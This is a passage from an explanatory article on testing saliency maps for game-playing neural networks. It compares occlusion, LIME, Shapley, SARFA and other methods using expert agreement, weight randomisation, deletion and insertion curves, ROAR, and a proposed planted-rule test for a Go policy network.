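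The second test started from positions where the player to move was a slight favourite and removed pieces in order, starting with those ranked least important. A good ranking should keep the win rate high for as long as possible. LIME and the Shapley estimate clearly did best, and occlusion and gradient times input did notably worse than the rest. Occlusion did well in the first test but may have done poorly here because it gives low ranks to both pieces in a pair that back each other up, so the test soon removes both. LIME and the Shapley estimate also use boards with many pieces missing, so they can show that one of the two has to stay.

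For the third test, Pálsson and Björnsson removed nothing and recorded the score of the piece that went on to reach the far row, four single moves before the win. LIME and the Shapley estimate again scored it highly, while occlusion gave it the lowest scores of all. Those low scores aren't necessarily wrong, because the player might have won with another piece if that one had been missing.

The researchers concluded that LIME and the Shapley estimate performed best overall. But all three tests measure how important a piece was in games played with search, while the maps explain the network's value output. If the network misjudged a piece, a map that accurately showed this would do worse on the tests. The researchers also trained a model to predict the score a map gave each piece from simple facts about the piece. How far the piece had advanced was the best predictor for occlusion, integrated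 gradients and the Shapley estimate. Ranking pieces by row alone would therefore have been a useful eighth method, because it would have shown how much the maps add to that simple rule.

Neither this study nor the one by Czech and colleagues compares the methods on a policy network, so their results don't show which works best for predicted moves. In Breakthrough, removing a piece almost always leaves a position that the value output can evaluate. When the output is a move distribution, the removal can also make the predicted move impossible or a new one possible, and neither change affects a gradient. The methods might therefore rank differently for predicted moves. They might also rank differently in chess or Go, where pieces or groups interact over much longer distances than on a board of thirty squares.

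## How can a map be checked?

A map's fit with human judgment and its faithfulness to the network need separate tests. Players can judge whether the highlighted pieces make sense, or whether seeing them helps to find the right move. Testing faithfulness takes an experiment on the network itself, such as changing its weights, inputs or training data. Huber and colleagues make the same distinction and warn that user studies alone may only measure how convincing a map looks.

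### Agreement with experts

Puri and colleagues collected 100 chess puzzles, each with a single correct move. Three players rated above 2200 marked the pieces that mattered for each correct move, and a piece counted as important if at least two players marked it. The researchers measured how well saliency scores separated the important pieces from the rest, using the area under the ROC curve, or AUC. The AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen important piece has a higher score than a randomly chosen unimportant one. Random scores give about 0.5, and perfect separation gives 1.

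SARFA's AUC was 0.92, higher than either older score's. Puri and colleagues also used these puzzles to compare ways of combining SARFA's two parts, so 0.92 may slightly overstate how well their chosen version works.

When Stockfish solves a puzzle by search, its evaluation should depend largely on the pieces that make the combination work, so a map's agreement with experts is reasonable indirect evidence that the map is faithful. The same can't be assumed of a policy network, which may rely on pieces that experts would leave unmarked, such as the g2 pawn in Lin and colleagues' mating position.

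It would be useful to compare maps with a simple rule, such as ranking the pieces by their distance from the move's destination. In tactical puzzles, this rule might already agree quite well with experts. If it scored 0.85 without running the engine, a map's score of 0.92 would be much less impressive.

Puri and colleagues also checked whether the agreement holds after small changes to the board. They removed one random piece that the experts considered unimportant from each puzzle, made new maps and recalculated the AUC. They repeated this with a random piece that SARFA rated unimportant. The AUC was 0.92 both times, so the agreement doesn't depend on irrelevant pieces staying on the board. But an average over 100 puzzles could hide individual maps that changed a lot. For example, if two pieces back each other up, removing one should raise the other's score, but a random choice will seldom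 remove a piece from such a pair.

### Help for players

In another experiment, 40 players rated between 1600 and 2000 tried to solve 15 puzzles with an average difficulty of 1800. They saw each puzzle either without a map or with a map from one of three methods.

| Map shown | Puzzles solved | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| None | 56.67% | 77.53 s |
| SARFA | 72.41% | 67.02 s |
| Greydanus and colleagues | 40.84% | 70.95 s |
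| Iyer and colleagues | 24.60% | 102.26 s |

Players were faster with the maps of Greydanus and colleagues than with no map, but they solved fewer puzzles. Puri and colleagues observed that these maps often confused people by highlighting pieces unrelated to the tactic.

The last row contradicts the paper's text, which calls the maps of Iyer and colleagues marginally better than no map. In the table, players with these maps solved less than half as many puzzles as players with no map and took about 25 seconds longer. One of the two must be wrong, so the result for these maps is unreliable. The paper's introduction also reports that SARFA gives nearly 25% better accuracy and a 31% reduction in time compared with existing approaches, but neither figure follows from the table in any obvious way.

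The table has no margins of error. If every player tried every puzzle and the four conditions were equally common, each percentage is based on about 150 attempts. A rate near 57% would then have a standard error of about 4 points, and probably more, because attempts by the same player aren't independent. SARFA's 16-point lead over no map is probably real, but its size is uncertain.

The maps also worked as hints, since they explained the moves of an engine that could solve the puzzles. Highlighting the pieces involved in the solution would have helped the players even without an engine. A faithful map of a network that had chosen the wrong move would probably have made them do worse. The experiment is good evidence that SARFA maps can be useful, but it doesn't test whether they are faithful.

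### Planted shortcuts

An experimenter can test a map against a known answer by planting a shortcut. They train a network to use a particular cue and then check whether the map marks it.

Greydanus and colleagues checked their saliency maps in three Atari games. At the top of each frame they added "hint pixels" that encoded the action to which a strong expert agent assigned the highest probability. They trained one group of agents to imitate the expert with these hints, so the agents could copy the answer. A control group received random hint pixels and had to use the game itself. After three million frames, every agent scored at or above human level. The researchers couldn't distinguish the two groups by watching them play, but the saliency maps differed clearly between the groups in all three games.

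The researchers then asked 31 students which of two Breakout agents had the more robust strategy. The students answered once after watching plain videos and again after watching the same videos with saliency maps. Converted from percentages, their answers were:

| Answer | Plain video | Video with maps |
|---|---|---|
| The control agent (correct) | 11 | 18 |
| The agent with hints | 15 | 8 |
| Can't tell | 5 | 5 |

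When students watched the plain videos, 21 chose the ball as the main information used by the agent with hints. When they later watched the videos with the maps, 21 identified the hint pixels. Because everyone saw the plain videos first, some students may have changed their answers just because they were watching the agents a second time. A comparison group that saw the plain videos twice would show the size of this effect.

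Passing this test shows that a map can reveal strong reliance on a cue in a fixed place, but reliance spread across many pieces may be much harder to find.

Huber and colleagues doubt that planted cues suit agents trained by reinforcement learning, because there is no ready-made dataset to modify and it is unclear how an artificial feature should affect a long-term strategy. This objection is weaker for a policy network trained on a dataset of positions and moves, because an experimenter can add a cue to the positions and change the move the network must predict.

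### Randomising the weights

*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) proposed comparing a network's maps before and after replacing its learned weights with random ones. One version randomises progressively more of the network, layer by layer, while another randomises only a single layer. For the linear function $f = w_1x_1 + w_2x_2$, the gradient map is $(w_1, w_2)$, so changing the weights changes the map.

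Huber and colleagues ran the sequential version on 1,000 screens from each of four Atari games. They measured the similarity of the maps by pixel ranking, local structure and edge pattern. Occlusion and SARFA passed. The original score of Greydanus and colleagues depended too little on the output layer. LIME passed on ranking and structure, but its maps kept much the same edges after randomisation. This may be only weak evidence about LIME's faithfulness, because LIME gives one score to each patch of similar pixels, and the outlines of the patches depend only on the picture.

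Board maps have a similar problem, because maps made by removing stones are zero on every empty point. Suppose a 19 by 19 board has 40 stones, and two maps give them scores drawn independently at random between 0 and 1. Across the whole board, the maps will still have a correlation of about 0.73, because they share 321 zeros. The comparison should therefore include only the occupied points.

A network with random weights can also reveal effects that come from the rules of the game. Suppose it gives each of 40 legal chess moves a probability of 2.5%. Removing a queen that has 15 of those moves raises each of the others to 4%, so the queen gets a score for every move by another piece, even though the network has learned nothing. Limiting the comparison to moves that are legal in both positions prevents this.

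*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) reports that the test's result also depends on the choice of input images. The images built for the study contained several objects, only one of which determined the correct label. On these images, plain gradients and guided backpropagation, which blocks negative signals on the way back through the network, both gave maps visibly different from those of a random network. Both methods passed, so the test gave no reason to prefer one to the other. A similar test in Go should use positions where the chosen move clearly depends on particular stones.

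Huber and colleagues say that weight randomisation identifies methods that don't work at all, but doesn't measure how well the others work. Occlusion of a single move is likely to pass this test because every score comes directly from the network's output, but leaked input planes or a poor replacement could still make the map misleading.

### Deletion and insertion curves

Another group of tests checks the order in which a map ranks the pieces. *RISE* (Petsiuk, Das and Saenko, 2018) proposed two such tests for images. In the deletion test, the analyst removes parts of the input one step at a time, starting with the highest-ranked, and plots the output after each step. A good ranking makes the output fall quickly, which leaves a small area under the curve. The insertion test starts with everything hidden and restores the parts in the same order, so a good ranking gives a large area.

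For a board with $n$ pieces, let $x_k$ be the position after $k$ removals. The deletion area is

$$D = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n} \frac{f(x_{k-1}) + f(x_k)}{2}$$

The insertion area uses the same formula, with $x_k$ as the position after restoring $k$ pieces. If $f$ is the probability of one move, the pieces that make the move possible must stay on the board throughout.

Petsiuk, Das and Saenko argue that these tests avoid the need for human judgement. *A Survey on Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Cheng, Yu and Xing, 2025) describes removal tests as the usual way to test whether an explanation reflects an agent's behaviour.

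The deletion test favours occlusion, because both remove pieces and measure the change in output. If the test uses the same replacement and the same output as the occlusion map, the output after the first removal is $f(x_1) = f(x) - d(i)$, where $d(i)$ is the removed piece's occlusion score. Removing the piece with the highest score therefore gives the lowest possible output, so no other method can beat occlusion at this step. If the pieces' effects are additive, occlusion gives the best possible curve at every step.

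An occlusion map can still do worse than a Shapley map on a deletion test when either of two pieces is enough to produce the same effect. Suppose a Go network's probability of extending a ladder is the sum of two amounts: 0.8 if at least one of two ladder breakers, A and B, is present, and 0.1 if an unrelated stone C is present. Occlusion gives each breaker a score of zero, because removing one leaves the other in place, and gives C a score of 0.1. The test removes the highest-scoring stones first, so it starts with C. The Shapley values are 0.4 for each breaker and 0.1 for C, so with those scores the test would remove the breakers first.

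| Ranking | Output during deletion | Deletion area | Insertion area |
|---|---|---|---|
| Occlusion: C, A, B | 0.9, 0.8, 0.8, 0 | 0.68 | 0.48 |
| Shapley: A, B, C | 0.9, 0.9, 0.1, 0 | 0.48 | 0.68 |

Occlusion leads after the first removal but has the worse area in both tests. Pálsson and Björnsson found something similar in Breakthrough, where occlusion did well when they removed one piece but poorly when they removed many.

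Researchers disagree about which of the two tests is better. Huber and colleagues left out deletion because they thought it too similar to how perturbation methods make their maps. *Making Sense of Dependence* (2022) prefers deletion because it starts from the real image, while insertion starts from a completely black one, unlike any normal input. It also reports that deletion favours sharp maps and insertion favours maps that spread importance more widely. In Go, insertion has a more natural starting point, since every ordinary game begins with an empty board, but the positions that follow may still be strange, with only a few middlegame stones on the board.

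The insertion tests of Huber and colleagues show how much the winner depends on the details. Besides occlusion and SARFA, they included LIME and RISE, which hides random parts of the screen many times and gives a pixel a high score if the output tends to be high when that pixel is visible. The table lists the best method for each combination of output and covering:

| Game | Q-value, black | Advantage, black | Q-value, random | Advantage, random |
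|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pac-Man | Occlusion | SARFA | RISE | RISE |
| Breakout | LIME | LIME | LIME | RISE |
| Frostbite | Occlusion | SARFA | RISE | Random map |
| Space Invaders | LIME | SARFA | RISE | Random map |

Overall, Huber and colleagues consider SARFA best for explaining the choice of action and occlusion best for explaining the value of the situation. But in two of the tests, a map of random numbers beat every method, partly because of a mismatch between the coverings. In the random-value advantage test for Frostbite, SARFA scored 0.20 with maps made by black covering and 0.73 with maps made by blurring, while the random map scored 0.40.

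*Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen, 2026) found similar problems in medical imaging. The study tested seven saliency methods on a transformer that classifies breast MRI scans, hiding parts of the scans in several ways, including black patches and attention masking. Attention masking stops the network from using a patch, so it needs no replacement value.

| Ranking | Deletion area, black patches | Deletion area, attention masking |
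|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.355 | 0.512 |
| Gradient Attention Rollout | 0.346 | 0.336 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.347 | 0.336 |
| HiResCAM | 0.358 | 0.417 |

Lower numbers are better. With black patches, even the best methods barely beat a random ranking, and HiResCAM, a variant of Grad-CAM, did slightly worse than random. With attention masking, all three were clearly better than random. Poolpol and colleagues suggest that black patches made the scans so unusual that the model's confidence fell whichever areas were covered.

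The target of the explanation mattered just as much. When Poolpol and colleagues averaged each method's maps over all possible diagnoses, Grad-CAM's deletion area rose from 0.336 to 0.475, and it fell from tied for first to worst of the methods, though still better than random. This resembles the difference between explaining one move and the whole move distribution.

The order of the top two methods also changed with the replacement, but their confidence intervals overlapped, so this is weak evidence that the replacement affects which one is better. The study covers one task, 116 test scans and a classifier that was right only 57% of the time. Its clearest lesson for board games is that a test should always include a random ranking and more than one replacement.

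Attention masking might also help with chess transformers, because masking a square's token would hide whether the square is occupied. But the network was probably never trained on inputs with a missing square, so its outputs might still be unreliable.

### Retraining after removal

Retraining deals more thoroughly with the problem of unfamiliar inputs. In *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) introduced a test called ROAR, for "remove and retrain". They used a saliency method to rank the pixels of every training and test image, and replaced a fixed share of the highest-ranked pixels with the average colour. They then trained a new network from scratch on the altered images. If the new network is much less accurate than the original, the removed pixels contained information that the remaining ones could not replace.

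A standard image classifier was right 76.68% of the time on ordinary images. Replacing a random 90% of the pixels cut its accuracy to 0.5%, but a network trained on images altered this way reached 63.53%. Most of the drop without retraining therefore came from the network's unfamiliarity with such images, not from the loss of information.

Hooker and colleagues also tested ROAR on artificial data with 16 inputs, of which only four were informative. They used the worst possible ranking, with the informative inputs last, and removed inputs in that order. Without retraining, accuracy soon fell, which made the ranking look good. With retraining, accuracy stayed the same until they had removed all 12 uninformative inputs.

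Plain gradients, integrated gradients and guided backpropagation did worse than a random ranking on photographs. Two methods that combine gradients from many noisy copies of an image did much better than random. The tests didn't include occlusion, so they don't show how well it would do.

ROAR has several limits, some of which Hooker and colleagues acknowledge. The retrained network isn't the one that produced the maps, and it can find information that the original ignored. If two inputs contain the same information, removing one may have no effect, so Hooker and colleagues repeated the test with different shares of the pixels removed.

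Blurry maps also seem to have an unfair advantage. *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) describes a method whose maps did slightly worse on ROAR than Grad-CAM's. After smoothing, its maps did about as well. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) also reports a persistent bias towards blurry maps in ROAR and in ROAD, a related test. One likely reason is that removing a whole area also removes neighbouring pixels that a new network could use to fill in the missing ones. On a board, a map averaged over 3 by 3 windows might therefore score higher on ROAR than one that marks the single stone the network used.

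ROAR could also penalise a map for correctly showing a harmful influence. Suppose a chess network often misses a mate because of an irrelevant pawn, as BT4 may have done with the pawn on g2. A faithful map would mark the pawn, but a new network trained on boards without such pawns might find the mate more often, and ROAR would count the higher accuracy against the map. The test measures how useful the removed pieces are for predicting good moves, not how strongly the original network relied on them.

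The computation is another obstacle. Hooker and colleagues made 540 altered datasets and trained five networks on each. This may be manageable for a small 9 by 9 Go network, but retraining a network such as BT4 from scratch would take far more computation than making any occlusion map.

### Testing the story told from a map

People usually want a map to explain a move as well as identify the important pieces, for example "the network sacrifices its queen because it sees the mate". In *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019) examined how researchers had used saliency maps to support such explanations of game-playing agents. They found 46 claims in 11 papers. Forty of the claims sought to explain the agent's behaviour, but only three had further experimental support.

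Atrey and colleagues propose stating each explanation of a map in a form that an experiment could refute: a certain object is salient, so the agent has learned to recognise something, and this leads to a certain behaviour. The experimenter then changes the game in a way that should have a predictable effect on the map or the agent if the explanation is right. They used a version of Atari games that let them move objects directly, which avoids the artificial images created by blurring or painting over pixels.

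A test on Breakout examined the popular claim that agents learn to aim the ball at a tunnel through the bricks. The map of one agent strongly marked such a tunnel. If the agent had learned a general idea of tunnels, the bright area should have moved with the bricks when they were shifted sideways. Instead, the tunnel became less prominent when it was shifted left and more prominent when it was shifted right. The pattern also changed when the bricks, ball and paddle were mirrored together. The agent may have responded to this particular tunnel, but the map doesn't support the claim that it aims at tunnels in general.

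In Amidar, a maze game similar to Pac-Man, the map often marked the score display as strongly as the player. Atrey and colleagues changed the displayed score in four ways, such as holding it constant or replacing it with random numbers. All four changes reduced the agent's reward, but by different amounts, while the brightness of the score on the map stayed much the same. The map correctly showed that the display mattered, but its brightness was a poor predictor of how much each change would reduce the reward.

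The researchers had also noticed that enemies seemed brighter when they were close to the player, which suggested that the agent had learned to avoid nearby enemies. Measurements over 1,000 frames didn't support this. Moving the enemies closer or further away also had almost no effect on their brightness.

Atrey and colleagues conclude that saliency maps are useful for exploring ideas but can't establish explanations on their own. Huber and colleagues object that when such a test fails, it isn't clear whether the map was unfaithful or people misread it. In Breakout, for example, the map could have been faithful to an agent that treats the left and right sides of the screen differently. The tests are strong evidence against people's interpretations of the maps, but much weaker evidence against the maps themselves. The tests also used only one type of agent and two games.

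Board games offer similar experiments with less programming. Rotating or reflecting a Go board doesn't change the game, so an explanation in terms of ladders or captures should still hold afterward. In chess, a left-right reflection keeps the rules the same if neither side can castle. Reflecting Lin and colleagues' position would put the g2 pawn on b2 and shift the mate from h7 to a7. If the pawn on b2 lowered the probability of the mate about as much as the pawn on g2 did, the network would be responding to a relation between the pieces. If it had no effect, we would need a reason why the explanation about overrated defence applies on only one side of the board.

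A good explanation of a map should also hold in new positions. If BT4 overrates defence in general, other pieces that protect the queen should also lower the probability of an immediate mate. The analyst should choose these test positions before looking at the network's outputs, because it is easy to find a few that fit the explanation.

### A test plan for a policy network

Planted rules provide a known correct answer against which to test a board map. The following plan is for a Go network on a 19 by 19 board. Each point has a letter from a to t, skipping i, and a number from 1 to 19, so the corners are a1, a19, t1 and t19.

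1. **Prepare the positions.** Collect positions with the move a strong player chose, and keep those where the corners and the points beside them are empty. Add one of the mover's own stones to a1 in a quarter of the positions, to a19 in another quarter and to both in a third quarter. Leave the rest unchanged. If the network has history planes, add the stones to every position in the history.
2. **Plant a rule.** Whenever the rule applies, change the target move to t19, which strong players almost never choose in such positions. Train a separate network for each rule in the table below. Also train a control network on the same boards with the original target moves.
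3. **Check what each network learned.** Use new positions to measure how often the network chooses t19 with each combination of corner stones. Also try an opponent's stone on a1 and the mover's stone on a2, since the network may have learned a broader rule than intended.
4. **Make the maps.** Use the log-odds of t19 as the output. Compare occlusion with gradients, Shapley values, a random ranking and a ranking by distance from t19.
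5. **Set the pass mark in advance.** For the first rule, for example, the map might have to rank a1 first in at least 95% of 1,000 new positions that have a stone there.

| The network should play t19 if | Expected result of single removal | Further test |
|---|---|---|
| There is a stone on a1 | a1 gets a high score | Remove a1 only from the current planes, to measure the effect of leaks |
| There is a stone on a1 or a19 | With both stones present, neither scores highly | Remove both together |
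| There are stones on both a1 and a19 | Both get high scores | Calculate the pair's score |
| a1 is empty | With a1 empty, no stone reveals the rule | Add a stone to a1 |

The training positions include boards with and without the corner stones, so removing one doesn't create an unfamiliar kind of board. Methods can therefore be compared without extrapolation affecting the results. The control network shows how much of a corner stone's score comes from its ordinary effect on the game.

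Occlusion is almost certain to pass the test on the first rule, because once step 3 has shown that the network plays t19 with a stone on a1 and not without it, removing that stone has to change the output. The test is still useful for finding errors in the code and for checking gradients, which aren't guaranteed to pass. The rules with backup stones and an empty corner are harder tests of removing one stone at a time.

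A chess version needs a different cue because removing almost any piece changes the game. The rule could depend on whether White's a-pawn is on a2 or a3, and the target could be the pawn move from h2 to h3 in positions where it is legal. The test would then move the a-pawn instead of removing it.

Weaker rules would show how sensitive each method is. Suppose the target changes to t19 in a random 10% of the positions with a stone on a1. The map should then be computed for the strong player's move instead of t19. If a well-trained network gives that move a probability of 60% without the corner stone, it should give it about 54% with the stone. The corner stone therefore lowers the move's log-odds by about 0.25, and ordinary stones nearby may easily have larger effects. Repeating the test with rules that apply 50%, 10% and 1% of the time would show how weak a rule can be before each kind of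 map fails to distinguish the planted stone from the others.
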